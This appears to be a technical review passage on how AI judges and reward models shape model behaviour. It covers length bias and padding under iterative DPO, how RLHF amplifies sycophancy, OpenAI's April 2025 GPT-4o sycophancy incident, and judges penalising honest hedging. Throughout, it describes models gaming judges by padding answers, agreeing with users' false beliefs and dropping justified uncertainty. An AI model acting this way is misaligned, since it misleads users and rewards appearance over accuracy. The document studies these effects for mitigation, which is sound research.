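A judge can also mistake a more informative answer for a correct one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges of answers about images, using data in which the more informative answer was wrong 32% of the time. The judges were right in more than 65% of cases. When the experimenters raised that share to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance, which suggests that they had mostly been picking the more informative answer.

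### Growth from round to round

The clearest record of answers growing longer comes from 2024, when many developers trained models by iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the iterative version, the current model writes both answers, a judge picks one, the model trains on the result, and the process repeats.

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, with a larger reward model as judge. The first round used existing answers, and the later rounds used the model's own. They evaluated the results on three benchmarks judged by GPT-4 models. AlpacaEval gives a win rate against GPT-4 Preview, both raw and statistically corrected for length. Arena-Hard gives a win rate on difficult questions, and MT-Bench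 gives a score out of 10.

| | Before training | One round | Three rounds | Three rounds with a length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 1,376 | about 2,060 | about 5,600 | 2,045 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 12.4% | 30.4% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 17.7% | 29.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 13.0% | 22.1% | 18.1% | 20.7% |
| MT-Bench | 6.59 | 6.50 | 6.41 | 7.02 |

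In the first round, answers grew by half and the model improved on most measures. Over the next two rounds, length nearly tripled and the raw win rate nearly doubled, but Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores fell. Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition in the long answers. The length-corrected win rate also rose, so the later rounds did bring some improvement, but the version with a length penalty did better on every measure except the raw win rate.

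Repeated rounds also weaken the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues made the latest model the new reference policy in each round, so the penalty limited only how far each model moved from the previous one. In the padding game from the previous section, with tau at 0.1, one round raises the padding share from 20% to 40%. If the developer then makes the resulting model the new reference policy and trains again, the share rises to 64%, and a third round raises it to 83%.

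In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote answers, scored them and then judged its own scoring. Choosing training pairs by score alone led to a "length explosion", so the researchers used the shortest answer scoring near the top as the preferred one and the longest scoring near the bottom as the rejected one. Over four rounds, the length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while average length rose only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters. The model also favoured longer explanations when it compared its own judgements, so the researchers had to filter those too.

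Growth was much smaller in a recent experiment. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained two models for 1,000 steps on open-ended tasks, using a reward model to score groups of 16 answers. Average output, including the models' private reasoning, rose by about 10%, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens (words or parts of words) in one model and from 6,571 to 7,199 in the other. The reward model was one of the newer ones that penalised verbose mathematics in the tests by Fein and colleagues. A reward model can evidently penalise redundancy in mathematics and still encourage somewhat longer output elsewhere.

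### Where growth stops

Suppose the best answer to a question takes 200 words, and each word beyond that lowers its quality by 0.001. A Bradley-Terry judge adds a bonus of 0.6 times the natural logarithm of the length, L. For answers of 200 words or more,

score = constant − 0.001 × (L − 200) + 0.6 × ln(L)

Shorter answers leave out too much to compete. In an answer of L words, one more word raises the bonus by about 0.6 / L and lowers quality by 0.001. At 200 words, the gain is 0.003, three times the loss. The two are equal at 600 words, and beyond that the loss is larger. The 600-word answer therefore has the highest score, and both players write 600 words at equilibrium.

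| Length in words | Win rate against the 200-word answer | Same, with an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 400 | 55.4% | 45.0% |
| 600 | 56.4% | 40.1% |
| 800 | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| 1,200 | 51.9% | 26.9% |
| 1,400 | 49.2% | 23.1% |

The equilibrium answer beats the 200-word answer about 56% of the time, although an unbiased judge would prefer the shorter answer about 60% of the time.

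A model can reach this length in small steps. Making an answer 10% longer always earns a bonus of 0.057, but the resulting loss of quality grows with length. If a model usually writes 200 words, the longer version beats its usual output 50.9% of the time. At 500 words it wins 50.2% of the time, and at 600 just under 50%. Growth therefore slows as the model approaches the equilibrium. A developer who compared the model only with its original 200-word answers could miss an overshoot, because longer answers keep winning that comparison up to about 1,340 words.

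In this example, the equilibrium length is the weight of the bonus divided by the penalty per word. Halving the weight to 0.3 gives 300 words, and at 0.2 or below the players don't pad at all. A weight of 0.6 is large but not absurd. At that weight, an answer ten times as long as an equally good one would win 80% of the time. This is close to the 81% that Huang and colleagues found for the pairs most unequal in length, though those votes also reflected differences in quality.

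The score is nearly flat around its peak. An 800-word answer wins 49.3% of its comparisons with a 600-word one, so even a mild KL penalty or a little noise in training can leave a model well below or above the equilibrium length. Two runs with the same judge may therefore end at different lengths, such as 500 and 750 words.

Now suppose the bonus never flattens and the judge adds 0.002 for every word, while quality still falls by 0.001 per word. Each extra word then raises the score by a net 0.001, however long the answer already is. The 200-word answer loses to a 1,000-word one 69% of the time and to a 4,200-word one 98% of the time. Every answer loses to a longer one, so there is no equilibrium unless something else limits length. With a maximum output length, both players write up to the maximum. If the bonus is below 0.001 per word, they don't pad at all.

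A KL penalty can limit the growth in length even with this judge, because a win rate can't exceed 1. At equilibrium, the penalty lets training multiply the odds of one answer relative to another by at most e^(1/tau), or about 22,000 when tau is 0.1. Very long answers therefore stay rare if they are rare enough in the reference policy. But when tau is 0.01, this limit is too high to matter, and resetting the reference policy each round raises it further.

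The experiment by Liu and colleagues was too short to show whether their judge's bonus would have flattened. There is reason to expect flattening when a judge rewards information, because the relevant points an answer can make eventually run out, and Hu and colleagues found that answers that repeat themselves lose.

The second stage of *RSI Arena* offers some evidence from human judges. Each agent received the votes on its model and had three days to improve it. One model's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its rating, measured against a fixed comparison model, rose more than any other's. The strongest model's median answer shrank from 519 to 305 tokens without losing standing. Both changes are consistent with judges preferring answers of a few hundred tokens, but the agents used different training methods and the visitors asked different questions in the two stages.

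### When longer answers are better

The example assumes that 200 words is the right length. If a model starts out too brief, growth is an improvement, and a judge that rewards length may be rewarding completeness. Zilinskas and colleagues raise this objection to removing the effect of length from rankings. They also compared their rankings with external tests of ability, before and after adjusting for length and style, and found no evidence that the adjusted rankings were better measures. If voters' preference for length and formatting were mostly error, we would expect the adjustment to help.

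Ordinary votes can't show whether judges reward information or padding, because longer answers usually contain more of both. To separate the two, Bharadwaj et al. and Lukassen et al. added only redundant text, but this rewriting can also make an answer less clear, which gives judges a good reason to mark it down. Fein et al. instead kept the answer correct while varying its length, which works for mathematics but is hard to do for advice or essays.

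Another way is to remove content, which *Judging the Judges* also did, in 25 pairs where one answer was cut short. All five judges preferred the complete version in 88 to 100% of cases, including the Llama and Gemini judges that favored padding. A judge can therefore favor completeness and still be exploited by padding. The test was easy, though, because a text that breaks off is obviously incomplete.

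Weng and colleagues trained versions of their two models with extra reinforcement for the shorter of the good answers. These versions wrote about 32% less than the models trained on quality alone and achieved 102% and 98% of those models' quality gains. About a third of the output therefore added nothing measurable on the benchmarks. However, part of the evaluation used GPT-4.1 as a judge, and some of the missing text may have been private reasoning that users would not have read.

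Whether a length bonus does harm also depends on the question. Suppose a harder question needs 600 words, and quality again falls by 0.001 for each word beyond that. With the same judge and the same bonus of 0.6 times the logarithm of length, the equilibrium is still 600 words, because an extra word adds no more to the bonus than it takes from quality. The bias does no harm there, but it triples the length of the answer to the simpler question. An average over all prompts would hide this difference, so a study of length bias should report results separately for questions that need short and long answers.

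## When does agreeing with the user beat correcting the user?

Like length, agreement is often part of a good answer, because users are often right. It becomes an exploit when the user is wrong and the judge still prefers the answer that agrees. Whether training makes such answers more common depends on how often the judge prefers them to corrections and on how often the model already gives them.

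### Agreement with a false belief

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's choices scores the answers. They consider prompts that convey a false belief, either openly ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or through the wording of a question. They set A to 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and define a policy's sycophancy as its average A over these prompts. In one of their examples, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. Confirming the guess gives A = 1, and explaining why muscle can't become fat gives A = 0.

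Other studies use a broader definition. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for instance, also measures how often models mirror a user's opinions and how far they protect the user's self-image when giving advice. Under the narrower definition, agreement is always a mistake, so any increase in it leaves the user worse off.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

When a judge gives scores, the best policy under a KL penalty has the same form as the penalised equilibrium described earlier, with the score r in place of the win rate, so each answer's reference probability gets a weight of e^(r/tau). Shapira and colleagues prove that

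change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/tau)) / average of e^(r/tau)

where the covariance and the average both run over the reference policy's answers. Because A is either 0 or 1, the covariance is the share of agreeing answers, times the share of correcting answers, times the difference between their average weights. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average weight.

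Suppose the reference policy confirms the guess about muscle 30% of the time, the reward model scores every confirmation at 0.5 and every correction at 0, and tau is 0.5. A correction then has a weight of 1 and a confirmation a weight of e, or 2.72. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72, or 0.36, and the average weight is 1.52. The agreement rate rises by 0.36 / 1.52, or 0.24, from 30% to 54%.

If the reference policy confirmed the guess only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident of the right answer is largely immune to this effect, but that holds only for moderate optimisation. With tau at 0.05, training would raise the share from 1% to over 99%.

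When optimisation is weak (tau is large), the condition is simpler. Agreement rises if the agreeing answers score higher on average than the correcting ones. The rise is roughly the share of agreeing answers times the share of correcting answers times the gap between their average scores, divided by tau. In the muscle example with tau at 5, that gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 5, or 2.1 percentage points.

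Under strong optimisation, the type of answer with the higher average score can become less common, because weights grow exponentially with score and a few very high scores can dominate. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers agree with the user, and each of these scores 1. The other half correct the user. Nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth, which is unusually clear, scores 3. The average correction scores only 0.3, so weak optimisation, with tau at 2, raises the share of agreement from 50% to 55%. But with tau at 0.5, the clear corrections get most of the weight and agreement falls to 15%. The reverse can also happen if a few agreeing answers are unusually persuasive.

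The same logic covers best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Let U be an answer's rank among the reference policy's answers, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The change in agreement is then N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), so as N grows, it depends increasingly on how common agreement is among the top-ranked answers. Suppose 30% of all answers agree, but 60% of the top tenth do. Picking the best of 8 raises agreement to about 46%, and the best of 32 raises it to about 59%.

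### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took trivia and common-misconception questions and added a user's doubtful suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, and three public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

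The gap also predicted the effect of optimisation. With best-of-N sampling, the chosen answer agreed more often as N grew on prompts where the average favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A publicly available version of the same model, given further reinforcement learning, also agreed more often than the version before it, but that comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

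The 30 to 40% figure is rough. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may also differ in tone, confidence and length, which Shapira and colleagues didn't control for. Some prompts also leave little to correct, such as one in which the user guesses the model's favourite colour. Taken at face value, the figure means these reward models favoured correction on most prompts. More optimisation makes things worse on the large minority where they didn't.

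### From raters to rewards

A reward model learns its preferences from people's comparisons of answers. Only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer and one correction, show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then average this over pairs drawn from the reference policy. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing answers and corrections. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

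Agreement can win most comparisons with correction and still have a negative average reward gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54.1% of comparisons overall. But the absurd answers have log-odds of −4.6, which brings the average log-odds down to −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average.

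If the raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds can be positive while the reward gap is negative, as Shapira and colleagues show with a four-answer example. They also prove that a strong enough bias toward agreement still makes the gap positive. If all the comparison probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted model misses them by 2 percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. Raters would meet that condition if they favored agreement about 55.5% of the time in every comparison.

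Raters may reward an answer for supporting whatever the user believes, so a reward model can learn to favour agreement even from a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side of a debate. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person holds the mistaken belief.

### The agreement penalty

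Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to training that stops agreement from increasing. Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that there is exactly one, and that training reaches it by subtracting a penalty from the score of each agreeing answer:

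penalty = tau × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

or zero if that number is negative. In the muscle example, this is 0.5 × log(2.72), or 0.5, which cancels the lead exactly. In the example with the unusually clear corrections, the penalty is 0.40 when tau is 2, although the gap between the average scores is 0.7. When tau is 0.5, no penalty is necessary.

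Because a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This version holds agreement down only on average. Both versions require a detector that identifies when the user is wrong and when the model agrees. Users' beliefs are often implicit, and a model trained against a faulty detector can learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

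The guarantee is also relative. A reference policy that confirms 30% of false beliefs will still confirm 30% after training with the penalty.

### The same condition for win rates

The theorem concerns scores, but it carries over to the pairwise preference game. The extension that follows is an original derivation and doesn't come from Shapira and colleagues. Let w be an answer's win rate against the equilibrium policy. At the penalised equilibrium, the answer's weight is e^(w/tau). The proof of the theorem requires only that each answer has a fixed number in the exponent, and w is fixed once the equilibrium policy is. It follows that

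change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(w/tau)) / average of e^(w/tau)

Under weak optimisation, the equilibrium policy is close to the reference policy, so average win rates against the reference policy determine which kind of answer becomes more common. If an agreeing answer beats a correction 60% of the time, agreeing answers have an average win rate 10 points higher than corrections. As with padding, this lead doesn't depend on the opponent's mixture. Agreement therefore spreads if it beats correction more than half the time.

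This condition differs from the one for scores. In the example with the absurd answers, agreement won 54.1% of mixed comparisons but had the lower average score, because a win rate counts a heavy loss the same as a narrow one. Weak optimisation of scores would therefore make the model agree slightly less, while weak optimisation of win rates would make it agree slightly more. Under strong optimisation, both methods end with the model always giving the ordinary agreeing answer, because it beats each correction 60% of the time and has the highest score.

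A penalty works in the game too. If agreement beats correction 60% of the time and these are the only two answers, taking 0.1 from a player that agrees and giving it to the opponent cancels the advantage. But the proof that the penalty is the smallest possible adjustment doesn't carry over, because penalising one player for agreeing also changes the opponent that the other player faces.

### When the learner misreads the feedback

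So far the learner has responded to the judge's actual preferences. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if the learner has a wrong model of them. Their learner chooses between an agreeing answer and an honest one, each with its own probability of approval. If its model of the feedback is correct, the unique equilibrium is to give whichever answer earns approval more often.

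The mistaken learner assumes that if agreement earns approval with probability θ, honesty earns it with probability 1 − θ. It fits θ to the feedback on its own answers and then picks the answer with the higher estimated approval rate. Suppose agreement really earns approval 60% of the time and honesty 80%. A learner that always agrees observes 60% approval, infers that honesty would earn only 40%, and keeps agreeing. A learner that is always honest observes 80%, infers that agreement would earn 20%, and stays honest. A learner that starts out agreeing more than 75% of the time, and is honest otherwise, settles on agreeing.

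| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | Outcome with a correct model | Outcome with the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | Agreement | Agreement |
| 40% | 70% | Honesty | Honesty |
| 60% | 80% | Honesty | Either can persist |
| 30% | 40% | Honesty | Switches back and forth |

In the last row, both answers earn approval less than half the time, so whichever one the learner gives, the other looks better. Raising honesty's approval rate above agreement's is therefore not enough to make this learner settle on honesty. Honesty is the only lasting outcome if it earns approval more than half the time and agreement earns it less than half the time.

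The trap depends on a judge that rates answers one at a time. When the judge compares an agreeing answer directly with an honest one, their win rates sum to one, so the learner's assumption is correct and the trap disappears. It could return if the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer, since both could then win more than half the time. Many training methods also sample several answers to the same prompt, so the model gets separate feedback on honesty and agreement and doesn't have to infer one from the other. This protection fails if the model has almost stopped giving honest answers.

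Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on six models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They varied the two approval probabilities across 100 combinations, and each model made 50 consecutive choices while seeing its last ten choices and their results. The models nearly always chose honesty where it was the only predicted outcome, and mostly chose agreement where agreement was. Results varied widely between runs when both answers usually earned approval, and the models switched answers most often when neither did.

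These experiments changed only the prompt text, not the models' parameters, so they show how models respond to a short record of rewards and not what training does to them. The switching also has a simpler explanation. A model that repeated an answer after approval and changed it after disapproval would switch on nearly two thirds of its turns in the last row of the table, without inferring what determines the feedback.

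### Do judges prefer agreement to correction?

Both theories take the judge's preference as given. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the early evidence for that preference. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers from a human preference dataset according to 23 features, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

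"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested, on 266 misconceptions, the preference model used to train Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. Each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. These answers beat a bare correction on 95% of the misconceptions. A correction that also explained the mistake usually beat them, but agreement still won on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. In a game with only these three answers and no KL penalty, the explained correction would be the equilibrium for most misconceptions, and agreement would be the equilibrium for up to 45% of the hardest.

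Human raters, too, usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder questions. These raters didn't hold the misconception and couldn't look anything up. Users who do hold it would probably prefer agreement more often than these raters did, and raters who can check the facts would probably prefer it less often.

Optimising against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling reduced two of the three forms that Sharma and colleagues measured, but some forms increased during reinforcement learning. In a harder test, a model instructed to agree wrote 4,096 answers to each of the most difficult misconceptions. The answer the preference model ranked highest was sycophantic in about 75% of cases, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The preference model therefore often ranked a sycophantic answer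 first when a truthful one was available.

Newer reward models vary widely in how often they switch to a user's wrong answer. Fein and colleagues took questions that five of them answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. On school mathematics, the share of verdicts that switched to the user's answer ranged from 25% to 87%. Within one family, the 8-billion-parameter model switched less often than the 0.6-billion-parameter model on all four sets of questions, for example 25% against 60% in mathematics. Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, found that their three models had similar rates to one another.

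In the largest recent study of human votes, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separate agreement the user deserves from agreement the user doesn't. They graded answers from three datasets of human preferences on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often the more agreeable answer won when the two answers differed. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

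| Dataset | More agreeable answer wins | Gap on correct factual claims | Gap on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58.8% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 58.9% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 52.5% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user is right. When the user is wrong, the results differ between datasets. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own questions, shows a strong preference for validating mistaken moral claims, while Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries to study differences in values, shows a slight preference against it. The Arena result fits the conjecture that people are most lenient about their own mistakes, but the datasets differ in their questions, instructions and raters, so this is weak evidence.

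The equilibrium also depends on whether a model can tell when the user is wrong. A model that can tell faces one game when the user is right and another when the user is wrong, and a preference for agreeing with correct users does no harm. Otherwise, the model may learn to agree in general, because the votes favour agreement on average in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train models on the votes.

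They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against prompted judges. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had a language model write grading rules that emphasised each value or favoured its opposite. Some rules were openly sycophantic. Under those for social harmony, the judge was supposed to reward answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong."

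After 1,000 steps, models trained under the emphasised rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under the opposite rules and 37.9% under neutral ones. The gap between the emphasised and opposite rules was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped. Twenty values picked at random gave differences in both directions. A judge's instructions can evidently create pressure to agree, but in this much training the effect was small even for values chosen to produce it.

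### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known sycophantic update involved direct feedback from users. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

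The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The mean-gap condition shows how that could happen. Suppose, for illustration, that agreement scores on average 0.3 below correction on the main signal and 0.5 above it on the users' ratings. The combined reward then favours agreement once the ratings have more than 37.5% of the total weight, and favours correction below that. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse the direction of training. The ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in such ratings.

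The tests before release mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Those signals had the same weakness as the reward, because if users like agreement, a more agreeable model will do well both in training on their ratings and in a trial where they choose the version they prefer.

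OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. It also reported that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since measured a similar effect in 14 models. Placing a short profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The profiles and questions were artificial, but the pattern makes sense because a model can agree more effectively when it has more information about the user's views.

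### When in training does agreement appear?

Optimisation can amplify only what the reference policy already does, so it also matters where the behaviour comes from. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the released model. They used multiple-choice questions, which let them read the probability of each option directly.

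Even before later training, every base model shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Base models also gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Later training didn't change which source had more influence in 196 of 200 such comparisons, but it made models much more confident in their answers, so the same suggestion changed fewer of them. A low rate of changed answers can therefore reflect confidence rather than resistance to the user.

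Models mostly began giving in to users' objections after the base-model stage. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be tested largely kept their correct answers. Released models dropped more than half of the answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6 and 52% of those they had given with the highest confidence. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer, the trained models switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

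This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example conversations. Preference training then reduced it in one family of models, Tülu-3, and increased it in another, OLMo-2. We would expect this difference if the effect depends on whether the preference data favour agreement, but Yao and colleagues didn't measure whether they did.

The finding also limits what the agreement penalty can do. Preference training usually uses the fine-tuned model as its reference policy. In Tülu-3, that version gave in to users most often, so a rule against exceeding its rate would have permitted more sycophancy than ordinary training produced. The experiments mainly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, and models that reason before answering may behave differently.

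### When agreement harms somebody else

In most tests, agreeing with the user doesn't visibly hurt anyone else. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) had the user describe a bet with a friend and ask who won, so that wrongly siding with the user would visibly hurt the friend. They used 100 factual questions, made the user right in half the prompts, and varied whose claim came first. Each model gave 20,000 verdicts. The table averages over the two orders, and the last column compares the user's total share of wins with the 50% that an even-handed model would give.

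| Model | User wins when right | User wins when wrong | Overall lean towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 82.8% | 3.4% | −6.9 points |
| Mistral Large | 84.6% | 6.0% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 21.2% | +3.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.0% | 18.2% | +6.1 points |

GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the user, while Claude and Mistral favoured the friend. Every model was more likely to side with the user when the user's claim came last. Gemini picked a mistaken user as the winner 12.5% of the time when the user's claim came first and 23.9% when it came last.

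Claude and Mistral stopped leaning against the user when there was no bet. In two further tests, one person answered a question and the user asked either "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" All four models then leaned towards the user, though one model's lean was within the margin of error. Claude and Mistral therefore had no general tendency to disagree with users, and leaned against them only when somebody would lose the bet.

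A single fixed bonus for agreement can't produce this pattern, because it would favour the user in both settings. If these models learned the difference from their judges, then the judges' preference for agreement must shrink or reverse when agreeing would harm a third person. Ben Natan and Tsur suspect that the difference comes from human raters' ideas about fairness, but they tested only the finished models. Having reward models score both verdicts on the same bets would test that explanation.

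## When does a hedged or vague answer win?

Researchers use the word "hedging" for several kinds of caution. A grading prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026), for example, counts an answer as hedged if it contains statements of uncertainty, caveats or opposing arguments. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) defines hedging more narrowly, as words that limit a claim, and excludes empty filler. Judges can punish expressions of doubt while rewarding broad statements that commit to little. Middle positions meant to offend nobody do well or badly for other reasons.

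### Words that express doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how judges respond when phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" are added to answers without changing their content. In one test, Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons when neither model's answers contained such phrases, and 22.8% when its own answers expressed doubt. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, expressing doubt lowered GPT-4o's score by about 1.57 points, a larger effect than the 0.41 points gained by padding in the exercise example.

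Answers that expressed confidence also did worse than plain ones. The table shows how often five judges picked a correct answer over a wrong one, which was always stated plainly.

| Judge | Correct answer plain | Correct answer sounds confident | Correct answer sounds doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
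| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% |

The stronger judges were less sensitive to tone, but newer reward models still penalise doubt. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to benchmark questions and scored them with five reward models. They argue that a sound judge should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

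When a judge penalizes doubt, a player can exploit it by sounding more confident than is warranted. Suppose a player can give the same answer with or without expressing doubt, and the judge deducts 1.57 points for doubt. The plain version then wins 83% of comparisons between the two. With tau at 0.1 and a reference policy that hedges 20% of its answers, the equilibrium policy hedges just under 1%. The penalty applies even when the doubt is justified, so training removes honest warnings along with needless ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that penalizing length can also make a model overconfident.

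Phrases expressing confidence or doubt barely affected human judges in the 2024 experiment. Annotators marked 100 answers as right or wrong, and their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain and confident versions and 87.0% for the doubtful ones. But they had a reference answer, so they didn't need to rely on tone.

People who can't check an answer respond to its tone. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read messages from a worker who was placing puzzle pieces and judged whether the placements were right. Only 36% were right on the puzzles discussed here. With generic messages, participants rated correctness at 77.6 out of 100 on average and accepted 78.3% of the wrong placements. With more detailed messages, the figures were 67.3 and 57.1%, and with hedged messages they were 56.1 and 36.4%. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would therefore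 teach it to drop its hedges, even though the hedges helped people catch mistakes. It also mattered which messages were hedged. When the model's measured uncertainty determined this, participants accepted 50.2% of the wrong placements.

### What would make honest doubt pay

Suppose a player believes its answer is correct with probability c. For a hedge, the judge takes p points from a correct answer and gives b extra points to a wrong one. Hedging raises the expected score if

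(1 − c) × b > c × p, or c < b / (b + p)

If p is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the player should hedge whenever its confidence is below 60%. For the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, b is typically negative, because a hedge lowers the score of wrong answers as well as right ones. When b is negative, the plain version does better at any level of confidence and against any opponent.

A judge can reward hedges on wrong answers only if it can recognise which answers are wrong. If it can't, it has to treat all hedges alike. Without a KL penalty, players will then hedge either always or never, so a hedge carries no information.

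In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a judge that can't check answers and has no other information should pick the unhedged one. But players can respond by deleting the hedge and leaving the error, and as more of them do this, an unhedged answer becomes weaker evidence of knowledge. Hedges were already a poor guide to errors in these tests, since 75.3% of the wrong answers had none.

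Hedges can indicate how likely a claim is to be right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports the accuracy of claims a Qwen model made from memory, grouped by the model's wording. Claims with a phrase such as "I am confident" were right 79.9% of the time, those with "I believe" or "likely" 41.7%, and those with "not sure" or "possibly" 28.3%. However, two thirds of the claims had no such wording, and 58.7% of those were right.

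The same phrase can also reflect different levels of confidence on different tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it. For GPT-5, using a phrase's average confidence to predict confidence in new sentences gave an error of 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Different phrases also tended to reflect similar levels of confidence. A judge that assigned each phrase a fixed value would therefore often misread it.

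Fein and colleagues removed the direction in their reward models' activations that separates hedged from plain answers. The models then treated hedges more sensibly, each preferring plain answers on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly and hedged answers where it had ranked them wrongly. This rewards hedging on questions that are hard for the judge, which may not be the questions on which the player is guessing.

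### Broad answers that commit to little

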